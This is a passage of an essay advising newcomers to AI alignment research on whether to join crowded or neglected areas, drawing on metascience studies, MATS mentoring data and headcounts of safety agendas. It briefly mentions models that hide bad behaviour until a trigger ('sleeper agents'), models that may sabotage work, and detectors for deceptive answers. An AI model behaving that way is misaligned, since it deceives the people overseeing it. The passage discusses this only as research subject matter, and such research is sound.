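Most research using these databases measures novelty, meaning whether a paper connects things nobody had connected before. This differs from neglectedness, because a paper can make a new connection in a crowded area or repeat a familiar one in an area with few researchers. Still, someone working in a neglected area will probably make more new connections than someone in a crowded one, so the results have some bearing on the newcomer's choice.

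### Whether risky topics repay the people who choose them

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, published in a journal in 2015). They used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals whenever the same paper dealt with both. A "jump" paper introduces a chemical new to the network. A "new" paper links two known chemicals for the first time, and a "repeat" paper contains only links that earlier papers had made.

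Between 1983 and 2008, about 86% of the links in published papers were repeats, 12% were new and 2% were jumps. These shares barely changed, even though the number of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times. Many untried links must be worthless, but scientists apparently didn't respond to the growing room for new work. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, a study of yeast biology, found a similar preference for the familiar. By 1995, researchers had found protein interactions involving 390 genes. If they had found the same interactions in random order, they would have covered about 655 genes by then.

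Once published, the riskier papers received more citations. Repeat papers averaged 8.38, new papers 11.00 and jumps 12.90. Citations to the rarer kinds also varied more, so some of those papers attracted less notice than ordinary ones.

These averages leave out projects that never produced a paper. Foster and colleagues therefore calculated how often a risky project would have to succeed to be worth choosing for a researcher maximizing citations. A new project must be at least 76% as likely as a repeat project to produce a paper, and a jump at least 65% as likely. If 80% of repeat projects succeed, for example, the break-even rates are 61% for new projects and 52% for jumps. They thought risky projects were unlikely to succeed that often, and concluded that the extra citations don't make up for the extra risk.

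That conclusion depends on a guess about success rates, since the data contain no failures. It also assumes that every failure takes equally long. Suppose repeat projects take a year whether or not they work, while jumps take a year if they work but fail within three months if they don't. A researcher who starts a new project as soon as the last one ends would then break even on jumps with a success rate of about 21% instead of 52%. A newcomer considering a long shot therefore has reason to ask how soon she would know that it had failed.

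Foster and colleagues think scientists take risks mainly for a chance at fame. They collected papers that 7,594 winners of 137 prizes wrote in the 30 years before each award, and found more jumps than usual and more new links between chemicals already in the same cluster of research. This shows that winners took more risks than other scientists, but not that taking risks gives anyone a good chance of winning. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the winners started more risky projects, had better foresight or were luckier.

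### Whether cautious choices slow a field down

A strategy can be sensible for each scientist and still be bad for the field. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) used a similar network to study how scientists' choices affect the pace of discovery. Using papers from 1976 to 2010, they counted how many experiments a strategy would need to uncover a given share of the links known at the end of that period (the science writer Philip Ball describes the method in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*). Scientists' actual strategy, concentrating on molecules that were already well connected, needed more experiments than some riskier ones. Their preference for those molecules also grew stronger over the years.

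The best strategy depended on the age of the field. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that the researchers tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and that the more efficient ones became riskier over time. Rzhetsky said that concentrating on a small part of the network works for new fields, where many experiments are likely to reveal something. Alignment is young, and many of its popular topics are younger still, so the result supports leaving a topic that has been studied for decades more strongly than it supports avoiding one that became popular last year.

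Counting links is also a crude way to measure knowledge. Ball points out that explaining how a known drug works can be very useful without adding a link. And scientists in 1976 could not have picked out the best strategy by testing thousands of them, because that requires a network whose links are already known.

Scientists may also have had good reasons to leave some links untried. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* likewise found that biomedical scientists connect only a small share of the facts available to them, and that discoveries build up faster when the facts are already close together in the citation network. It suggests that scientists may lack the resources or interest to try other combinations, but also that many of these may lead to negative results. Rzhetsky and colleagues found that discovery would speed up if scientists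 published such failures, which supports the advice that alignment researchers should write up theirs.

### How long novel papers wait for recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers from 2001 across all scientific fields for 15 years. They treated each journal as a body of knowledge and looked for papers whose reference lists paired two journals that no paper had cited together since 1980. They gave more weight to pairings of journals that had little in common. To leave out trivial pairings, they ignored rarely cited journals and counted only pairings that a later paper reused within three years.

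One example is a paper by Peter Klein's team on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Nobody knew how the drug worked. The team showed that it blocks an enzyme involved in switching genes on and off, and their references paired a gene expression journal with psychiatry journals for the first time. Only 9 of the paper's 861 journal pairs were new, but they put it in the top 1% for novelty in its field. Its findings later prompted many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

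About 89% of papers made no new pairings. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each field "highly novel" and the other papers with new pairings "moderately novel". They compared both groups with papers that had no new pairings, adjusting for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration.

| Difference from papers with no new pairings, after 15 years | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
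|---|---|---|
| Average number of citations | +3% | +16% |
| Odds of being in the least-cited 10% | −5% | +15% |
| Odds of being in the top 1% | +13% | +57% |
| Odds of being in the top 1%, counting only citations from the paper's own field | about −10% | no clear difference |
| Odds of being in the top 1%, counting only citations from other fields | +37% | +95% |

Highly novel papers were therefore more likely both to become hits and to attract almost no notice. The 57% increase in the chance of a hit starts from a low base. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, a comparable highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance, so it is still very unlikely to be a hit.

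Recognition also came late. In the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1%. They pulled ahead only from the fourth year, and moderately novel papers took at least nine years. The journals that published highly novel papers also had impact factors about 17% lower than those that published comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is the average number of recent citations to its papers from the previous two years, so an editor who wants to raise it has a reason to avoid work that takes four years to catch on. But novel papers in leading journals were also recognized late. Journals may also take longer to handle more novel manuscripts, according to Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), which uses data on about 700,000 publications.

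If a funder reviews the newcomer's work after two years, a valuable result may look much the same as a worthless one. A safety method that developers ignore for four years may also reach them too late, after they have built the systems it was meant for. The newcomer can't assume that people will find good work on their own, and since most of the extra recognition came from other fields, she should probably explain her results to people outside her own area of alignment.

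Other ways of measuring novelty give less favourable results. Wang and colleagues cite Fleming's finding that patents combining technologies in unfamiliar ways received fewer citations on average, but with more variation. Azoulay and colleagues found that papers with unusual combinations of medical subject headings also received fewer citations. The evidence that novelty makes results more variable is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them better on average. Uzzi and colleagues found that papers with some unusual pairings among mostly conventional ones were more likely to be among the most cited. That pattern would favour a researcher who tests a neglected idea with methods her colleagues already trust.

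### How experts score novel proposals

Papers reach the record only if somebody supports the work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how grant proposals are evaluated by running a real competition at a leading research university. They randomly assigned proposals to expert evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They measured a proposal's novelty as the fraction of its pairs of medical subject headings that had never appeared together in the earlier literature. Evaluators systematically gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise.

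The second result is especially convincing because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random. Differences in the proposals are therefore unlikely to explain why specialists were harsher than non-specialists. But novelty wasn't assigned at random, so the highly novel proposals may have been weaker, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down. To find out, a funder would have to support some proposals regardless of their scores and compare the results.

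Either way, the newcomer should expect a highly novel proposal to score worse than a conventional one that she considers equally good. If a specialist in the area dislikes her idea, she can ask what that person thinks of other ideas there, since specialists may be hard on all of them. Enthusiasm from someone in a distant area is weaker evidence than it feels, because that person may not know enough to see the idea's flaws.

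### Why good problems attract too many people

Crowding is sometimes a sign that a problem is good, but Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show in *On the Direction of Innovation* that too many researchers rush towards the problems with the highest returns. In their model, researchers choose between different problems, and they crowd together even if every problem costs the same to enter and whoever solves one receives its full value to society. Dasgupta and Maskin's teams instead chose between approaches to one problem, and their bias arose because unusual approaches cost more or were less likely to work.

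Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems, one worth 100 and the other 60. Each researcher has a 50% chance of solving the problem they choose, so if both work independently on the same one, there is a 75% chance that at least one solves it. The expected total is 75 if both choose the more valuable problem and 80 if they split up. But each researcher expects 37.5 from sharing the more valuable problem and only 30 from working alone on the other, so neither will switch.

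With these chances, both researchers should work on the better problem only if it is worth at least twice as much as the other, but they will both choose it if it is worth just a third more. This happens because a researcher who joins a problem counts her whole share of the expected reward, even though part of that share is taken from the person already there.

Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses over time can be far larger. When somebody solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it has to retrain for another, so the amount of retraining grows with the number of people who chose that problem. Researchers also rush to solve good problems before their competitors do, whereas someone directing the whole field would know that a good problem left unsolved this year would still be there next year. In their model, competition can waste so much that the total value of research is no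 higher than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone tackles.

This second argument is weaker for alignment because some alignment problems have a deadline. If developers need a way to oversee a system before they deploy it, putting off the problem may mean not solving it in time, so a rush could be justified.

The model also doesn't imply that researchers should avoid important problems. Researchers crowd into problems with a high expected return for each person's effort, which may be easy problems of moderate importance. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe later work by Lee (2020) showing that a more valuable problem can attract too few people if it is also harder. Wentworth makes a similar complaint about alignment. A newcomer who accepts both results would look for important problems whose difficulty keeps others away, and would worry less about overlap there.

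A researcher's motives also affect how much she should fear that a rival will publish first. Suppose her rivals have an 80% chance of solving a problem this year and she has an independent 50% chance. If both succeed, she is equally likely to finish first or second. She then has a 30% chance of finishing first, but only a 10% chance of being the only one to solve the problem. Two thirds of her expected credit therefore comes from cases where somebody else would have solved it that year.

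A researcher who wants credit loses most of the reward by finishing second, but one who wants the problem solved, by whoever does it, loses mainly the time she spent on it. Finishing a month before a rival also matters much less to her, because everyone else gets the solution only a month earlier. She has less reason to rush her work, hide it from rivals, or compete at all. But she can't ignore credit entirely, because she may need it to get the job or grant that pays for her next project.

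A second team's check on a result is probably worth more if the teams are independent. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, whose title gives its main finding, studied claims that particular drugs interact with particular genes. The researchers had expected more robust results from separate teams that used different methods and drew on different earlier papers. A newcomer who joins a crowded topic may therefore contribute more by testing its main claim in her own way than by adding another result with the same code and data.

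### Whether AI tools narrow what scientists study

AI tools could make crowding worse if they help much more with some topics than with others. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted. They trained a language model to recognise the papers that used AI, 0.75% of the total, and checked its judgements against human experts' judgements.

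Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. Groups of AI-assisted papers covered 4.63% less of this space than groups of other papers, and they covered less in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields.

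Papers that built on the same AI-assisted work were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Some of these papers were very similar, which suggests that researchers were unknowingly duplicating each other's work. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds". Researchers in such a crowd lose much of the usual benefit of working on a popular topic, which is learning from each other.

A topic's popularity and funding were almost unrelated to how much its researchers used AI. The amount of available data mattered much more. If this pattern continues, topics may become neglected because they lack convenient datasets, regardless of their importance. An alignment idea could be neglected for this reason, and not necessarily because it is flawed. A newcomer could check by asking whether anyone has the data needed to test it.

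Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. They also compared two groups of papers, and because less than 1% of papers used AI, even a strong preference for a few topics among those papers could hardly have narrowed science as a whole. They excluded computer science, and most of their evidence comes from older machine-learning methods, with only a preliminary look at large language models. The study is therefore weak evidence about alignment researchers who now have AI agents do much of their coding.

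*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Research that used AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and received more citations in the short and long term, although the results depended heavily on how scientists used AI. Work that adapted AI to a particular scientific field did well on one of the novelty measures and on citations. Both studies could be right, because many papers can each combine ideas in a new way while all covering the same few subjects.

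### Citations and usefulness

Most of these researchers measured success by citations, but the newcomer wants to know how much difference her work would make. Citations can overstate or understate that. If two teams publish the same result a month apart and each paper receives 50 citations, both look successful, even though the second added little. A researcher who shows that a neglected safety method can't work might save five other people a year of work each and receive three citations.

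Citations also tend to favour crowded areas, even where an extra paper adds less, because a paper on a topic with 500 researchers has many more potential citers than one on a topic with five. In alignment, the most useful outcome might be that a company changes how it trains or monitors a model, and citations may never reflect that.

Citation averages can also make novel work look better than it is, because reviewers have already rejected some of the weaker papers. Suppose scientists submit 100 novel papers and 100 conventional ones, and in each group half would receive 16 citations and half would receive 4. A journal accepts all the conventional papers but is stricter about novel ones and rejects half of the weaker ones. The novel papers it publishes will then average 12 citations and the conventional ones 10, although the two groups were equally good when submitted. Abandoned projects distort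 the comparison in the same way, since most of them never lead to a submitted paper.

The people who choose novel topics may also differ from those who don't. A professor with a permanent job, a well-equipped laboratory and twenty years of experience can more easily survive the failure of a risky project, and may be better at picking one. If such people write a large share of the successful novel papers, their record will make a newcomer's chances look better than they are.

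## What leaving a crowded area costs in mentoring and feedback

A newcomer lacks a well-equipped laboratory and twenty years of experience, but in a busy area she can get much of the benefit of both from other researchers. In the earlier calculations, her idea's chance of success didn't depend on who was around to help. That chance will probably fall if she leaves the area.

### What a busy area supplies

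Suppose she joins a team that builds detectors for deception in language models. In her first week, her supervisor tells her that current models are too weak for one version of her question, which saves her two months. The team already has code for training and testing detectors. Earlier papers report how well simple detectors do, so she can tell whether hers is better. When she gets a surprisingly good score, a colleague notices that the deceptive answers in her data are longer than the honest ones, and the detector has only learned to measure length. If she fixes this and the detector still works, other groups can try it on other models and continue the work after she leaves.

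A researcher working on an idea that nobody else pursues is more likely to spend two months on a dead end. She has to build tools before she can run experiments, so she runs fewer. Without known baselines, she may mistake an ordinary result for a good one, and without knowledgeable reviewers, she may publish that mistake. Even a correct result does little good if nobody builds on it.

In the first example, her own idea had a 4% chance of success and a marginal value of 4, compared with 2 for the shared agenda. Suppose the 4% assumed normal support from five kinds of help (supervisor, tools, baselines, reviewers and successors), and each one she loses cuts her remaining chance by 15%. If she loses all five, her chance falls to 4% × 0.85⁵, or about 1.8%, and the marginal value of her idea falls to about 1.8, slightly below the agenda's. If she can replace the tools, baselines and reviewers,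 and loses only the supervisor and successors, her chance is about 2.9% and her idea is still the better choice.

Nobody has measured these losses, and they will vary a lot between projects, so the break-even point is easier to use than an estimate. In this example, she should choose her own idea only if losing the support would cut her chance of success by less than half.

### How much a mentor matters

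It is hard to measure what mentors contribute because strong students find strong mentors. If a famous professor's students do well, they might have done just as well with somebody else.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to get around this using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who never did but were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. Students choosing a supervisor could not know who would later win, so the matched mentors should have attracted similar students. They then compared the prizewinners' students who graduated before the prize with the students of the other mentors.

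Students of future prizewinners and students of non-winners got their first jobs at universities of almost identical rank. For about ten years, the students of non-winners had the better records, averaging 37 citations a year against 28. After that, the students of future prizewinners did better. Over their careers, they were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences.

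After Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the odds of winning a prize were 2.1 times as high, and the odds of election to the academy were 1.4 times as high. These figures may understate the effect of mentoring, because the adjustment holds the students' own citations constant and a good mentor probably raises those. They may also overstate it, because a student who can sense which of several similar professors has the best ideas may already be a better judge of research. Every student in the data had a mentor, so the study compares better mentors with worse ones and can't show what a newcomer loses by having none.

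Two of the other results complicate the case for staying in a crowded area. Students did worse when their mentor had more students, so a popular supervisor may have less to offer than her reputation suggests. Students also did best when they studied topics unlike their mentor's and wrote few of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues suspect that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to pick a problem or respond to a reviewer, which students can take to a new topic. In Kellogg Insight, Uzzi worries that remote work will weaken this, because people pass on such knowledge best face to face. Another possible explanation for the second result is that abler students find their own topics more often.

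A poor match with a first supervisor needn't be decisive. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than graduate mentors did. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) followed over 95,000 scientists and found that those with more than one supervisor went on to supervise more PhD students themselves. Having supervisors from different fields made scientists more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none. A newcomer who combines an alignment mentor with one from a distant field is taking a similar gamble.

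### The pivot penalty

Taking a mentor's skills to a new topic can also reduce the impact of a researcher's work. *The pivot penalty in research*, which Dashun Wang of Northwestern University and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, compares millions of papers and patents with their authors' previous work. The further researchers moved from that work, the less impact the new work had. The penalty also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers into new areas, which makes it less likely that the penalty arose only because weaker researchers were the ones who moved.

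A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought other explanations were possible. For example, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers tend to be recognized late, so an early citation count could make a good pivot look like a failure. The reviewer also questioned measuring how far someone has moved by journals instead of fields, since a researcher can start citing unfamiliar journals without really changing subject.

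The pivot penalty concerns how far a researcher moves from her own past work, so it is consistent with the finding that students do best on topics unlike their mentor's. A student can choose different topics from her mentor's at the start and then stay close to her own earlier papers for the rest of her career.

The penalty therefore applies less to a newcomer's first project, when she has little past work to leave, than to a later move. If she already suspects she will want to work on her neglected idea, she should look for a first project at the edge of her mentor's area that leads towards it. For instance, a student who wants to study how groups of AI agents might deceive people could begin by testing an existing deception detector on two agents that talk to each other.

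### Where alignment's mentors work

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors, received 87 applications from prospective mentors for its winter 2024–25 cohort. Together they asked for 223 participants, but MATS had room for about 80.

| Area | Would-be mentors | Accepted mentors | Participants | Participants per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 | 2.2 |
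| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 | 1.7 |

"Agency" covers theories of how ideal agents behave, how they interact and how to align them with one another. It had fewer mentors than oversight and control, but also fewer participants per mentor. Someone who leaves the busiest areas for a smaller one may therefore get more of a mentor's time, if the smaller area has a mentor. The table leaves out ideas that no mentor offered to supervise.

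Mentors are also spread across areas partly because MATS staff chose this. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability, and a year later it accepted only 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied to mentor. It relied on ratings from 12 advisers, of whom six worked on control or on attacking models to find weaknesses, and only one on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agency. To offset this imbalance, MATS accepted some mentors with middling ratings to widen the range of research, and paid special attention to specialist advisers in neglected areas.

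In summer 2026, MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Its experimental research is divided into streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* lists 13 streams on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capabilities, eight on interpretability and two on security. Mentors in control and oversight shortlisted 59 of their 627 applicants (9.4%) for possible offers, while mentors in security shortlisted 4 of 142 (2.8%). The security numbers are too small to prove much, and MATS has a separate security track, but a less popular area isn't always an easier place to find a mentor.

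Even a newcomer who finds a mentor may not get to work on her own idea. MATS lists several mentors who assign projects, and some tell fellows not to expect to pursue their own ideas during the programme. Others are open to proposals. Abram, who leads an agent foundations stream, discusses his current research with fellows and tries to settle on a topic with them by the second week. He offers each fellow an hour alone every week and a two-hour group meeting, more than the one-hour weekly minimum MATS tells fellows to expect.

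An hour of mentoring a week is not much, and a lone researcher might persuade someone experienced to give her nearly that. She would find it harder to replace the other fellows and the research managers who meet most of them weekly.

### What mentoring does for the next project

When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 said the programme had helped them by increasing their skills, 30 by strengthening their résumés, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common single answer, but respondents mentioned credentials and contacts together much more often. Only 123 people responded, and successful alumni were probably more likely to do so. The survey also had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend, so it can't separate the programme's effect from the talent of the people it accepted.

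The answers fit what employers say, though. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. The strongest signal in hiring, ahead of publications, was that someone the employer trusted had worked directly with the candidate. A newcomer who works alone for a year may therefore produce a good paper and still have nobody to vouch for her. That lowers her chance of getting the job or grant she needs for her next project, which the calculation for a single project doesn't include.

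Employers gave a shortage of senior staff as the main reason for being so selective. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, so organisations prefer people who need little supervision. More people volunteered to mentor for MATS than it could use, but meeting a fellow for an hour a week over one summer takes far less time than training an employee.

Many newcomers don't get to choose between working with a mentor and pursuing their own idea. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, even though it projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete such programmes in 2026. A newcomer rejected by every programme will lack a supervisor whichever topic she picks, which weakens the case for the crowded area. That area still has some advantages, because she can use its public code and baselines and compare her results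 with other people's.

She also shouldn't read too much into a rejection. MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Only accepted applicants received ratings, so the finding doesn't show how rejected applicants would have done, but it suggests that selectors have poor information.

### Perez's case for moving fast

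The usual advice to newcomers is that a respected researcher's willingness to supervise a project is itself a strong reason to do it. Newcomers' first ideas are often bad because they don't know what others have done or have misunderstood what the field is trying to achieve, and a supervisor can correct either mistake in minutes.

Ethan Perez's advice is compatible with this, but he emphasizes speed most. He thinks many areas of alignment lack experiments because people have long discussed problems without turning them into something they can run. A newcomer who turns one into an experiment adds something useful even if the topic is popular. Perez once woke up with an idea for a question that might reveal whether a model knows it is being tested, and tried it on some models before reading much about the subject. After a day or so of such experiments, he writes up the results and why they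 might matter, then uses colleagues' comments to help decide whether to continue.

One of his projects needed many questions to test whether models would express undesirable traits, such as a desire for power. He was paying a company to have people write them, and each round took about a week. In one weekend, he developed a working method that used a language model instead and could produce hundreds of evaluations.

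Perez counts it against a project if each experiment takes more than a day, and more so if the first one needs a month of preparation. Neglected projects will more often be this slow because nobody has built the tools. He makes exceptions for very good ideas, and thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback may have been one, since it probably took many months to develop. He also expects quick experiments to help less with conceptual questions. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about which kind of failure to demonstrate before the project that produced "sleeper agents", models trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears.

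For bigger decisions, he writes a two-page plan and sends it to people whose judgement he respects. The most relevant criticism at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded. A researcher working alone could easily spend a year without hearing this.

Perez's advice also counts against keeping the neglected idea as a side project. He estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project achieves almost nothing, because keeping up with the code, papers and meetings takes all that time. At 30 hours, she gets about ten useful hours. If this is roughly right, someone who splits a 40-hour week evenly between a popular agenda and her own idea may make no progress on either.

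All of this assumes, as Perez acknowledges, that the existing agendas are worth pursuing. Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 50% chance that the shared agenda rests on a mistake, so that nobody can succeed at it. Joining it is then worth 1 instead of 2, which is less than the 1.8 her unsupported idea is worth. But the 50% is her own estimate about an agenda she has never worked on, and she would probably learn more from working on it for a few months than from spending another month reading criticism of it.

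### Learning in one area and working in another

A newcomer can learn research skills by working on a topic she doesn't intend to stay with. Designing a fair comparison or noticing a suspicious result takes much the same skill in a crowded area as in an empty one. Perez recommends learning from experienced people even when unsure about their direction, and mentions researchers who worked with him, disagreed with his way of doing research, and left with a better idea of what they wanted to do. The studies of mentors also suggest that students benefit from applying a mentor's methods elsewhere.

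Quick tests can replace some of the feedback a researcher would lose by leaving a crowded area. According to MATS, researchers from Anthropic and other organisations pitch projects in one large MATS stream, and fellows get about a week to try them out before stating their preferences. She could likewise spend a week testing her own idea, with an experiment that would make her drop it if it failed. A positive result would also help her get advice, because a busy researcher can react to a graph more quickly than to a proposal. But she can't learn from a test whether the result matters or whether anyone will build on it.

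Whether she should learn first depends on how long she has. Suppose each project takes a year. If she starts on neglected ideas now, with partial support, each year is worth 2.9. If she spends two years on the shared agenda first, those years are worth 2 each, but the skills and contacts she gains make each later year on neglected ideas worth the full 4. After three years, starting now has produced 8.7 and learning first has produced 8. After five years, the totals are 14.5 and 16. If a pivot penalty reduced each of her later years from 4 to 3.5, the two plans would be equal after five years.

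A researcher who expects the decisive work on AI safety to happen in the next three years has more reason to start on her own idea immediately. Researchers planning longer careers are usually better off learning first, especially if they can move toward their own ideas gradually enough to avoid a large pivot.

Leaving later has become somewhat easier. MATS reports that about 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts received one, which gives them another 6 to 12 months of funded and increasingly independent research. MATS has also launched a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months on ambitious agendas. An independent project can also show employers that a researcher does good work without close supervision. Some employers told MATS that three-month fellowships are often too short to show this.

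A newcomer who first trains in a crowded area may never leave it. A few years of training change what a person finds interesting, and a good question can start to seem naive because no supervisor works on it. Some researchers suspect this happened in physics, where students curious about the foundations of quantum mechanics were told for decades to get on with their calculations. They think quantum computing could otherwise have started much earlier. To guard against this, the newcomer can write down before she joins why she believes in her idea and what evidence would change her mind. If she has lost interest two years later, she can check whether she has seen that evidence or has just absorbed her colleagues' tastes.

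### Whether AI assistants make it cheaper to work alone

AI agents can now write much of the code that a lone researcher once had to borrow or build, so she loses less by leaving an area with good shared tools. People at some leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that agents now build entire features on their own. But agents may do less to replace a supervisor. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones, because they could see when the code was badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite.

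These are impressions from interviews about engineering, not measurements of research, and models have improved since late 2025. They still suggest that an assistant helps a newcomer least with recognising that something has gone wrong, which is where she most needs a mentor. An agent can build and test the deception detector in an afternoon, but she will just reach the wrong conclusion sooner if neither of them thinks to check the length of the answers.

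In the same interviews, employers said they currently want mostly researchers who can quickly carry out experiments on existing agendas. But a majority of the technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. They also expected to need fewer juniors to run experiments. Many researchers learn judgement in those jobs, so newcomers may find it harder to get that training just as it becomes more useful.

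Before a researcher relies on an AI assistant in an area where nobody can check her work, she could use it to reproduce a published result in a crowded area. If she finds the mistakes in her version before looking at the original code, she is probably ready to work with less supervision.

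## Where alignment researchers work and which weaknesses their methods share

Before a newcomer gives up the support of a busy area, she needs to know which areas are busy and whether the methods developed there would fail in the same circumstances as hers. Published headcounts help answer the first question. We can answer the second only roughly, because it depends on how techniques will behave in conditions nobody has seen yet.

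### How many people work on what

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has the most detailed headcounts. It covers about 70 research agendas over the year to November 2025 and estimates the size of most of them in full-time equivalents, where two people working half-time count as one.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting a model according to how good its output is, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback | more than 500 |
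| Reverse engineering the algorithms inside models | 100–200 |
| Safeguards that block attacks and harmful output while a model is in use | more than 100 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering: steering a model by changing its internal activity | 20–100 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Control: getting useful work from models that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 |
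| Weak-to-strong generalisation: using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Scientist AI: building systems that explain and predict but have no goals | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions: a theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda: a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

These ranges are wide enough to change a newcomer's decision. Under logarithmic returns, she would add ten times as much to control if five people work on it as if fifty do. Five is probably too low, since MATS alone had 24 participants in oversight and control in winter 2024–25, although that category is broader than control and they took part for only some of the year. She also can't add up the rows for an interpretability total, because one person can appear under several agendas.

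Arb Research's *Methodology* page explains how the team found papers but not how they estimated headcounts. They searched for papers that mention AI alignment, AI safety or steerability, added the work of about 120 known safety researchers and a year of forum posts, and used language models for a first sort. About 700 of more than 2,000 links made it into the review. Ten friends in the field then read the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

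This method misses unpublished work and people who describe their work in other terms. Debate and agent foundations have entries but no headcounts. The team spent only about two hours on each entry, and some entries contained errors. The one on AE Studio, which has about 15 people looking for neglected approaches, originally listed three of the company's outputs under invented titles, along with a critique that doesn't exist. Arb Research corrected the entry after someone from the company pointed this out in a comment.

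Another count, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, started from organisations instead of papers. It found about 620 full-time equivalents at 68 technical safety organisations, up from about 300 in 2022, and a growth rate of 21% a year. Arb Research also estimates growth at around 20%. But the forum count puts each organisation in one category, so it counts all of Anthropic's safety researchers as working on interpretability. It also leaves out many academics. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley commented that the centre had about 18 technical staff working on safety, while the count listed 10.

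The two counts differ most in whom they include as alignment researchers. Arb Research counts more than 500 people in iterative alignment alone, because it includes the teams at AI companies that turn a raw model into a usable product. The forum count lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The field looks heavily concentrated on one family of methods if the newcomer includes the product teams, but interpretability and testing are among the largest areas if she leaves them out.

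Which count a researcher should use depends on her project. If she wants to make chatbots flatter their users less, she is competing with hundreds of people in product teams, who have commercial reasons to solve the same problem. She can leave most of them out of the count if she wants to know whether a model is hiding its goals.

### How fast an area fills up

A project can take years, and the number of people working in an area may change a lot in that time. Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) scored ten areas for how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected they would be in 2030. The scores are subjective and measure whether an area has made enough technical progress, not how much attention it gets.

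| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all ten areas | 6.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

Critch expected robustness to attract plenty of work because companies can't sell products that break in unfamiliar conditions. Agent foundations has no such commercial support. Critch estimated that MIRI's small staff produced about half of the world's progress on it, and that academic work on it had hardly grown in five years.

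The 2025 headcounts fit these forecasts fairly well. Interpretability has become one of the largest areas, and preference learning is central to the iterative methods that more than 500 people work on. Agent foundations may have become more neglected. According to the forum count, MIRI's work on it ended in 2024, and only three other groups specialise in it, with eight people between them. This is a loose check, because Critch was scoring progress rather than the number of people in each area.

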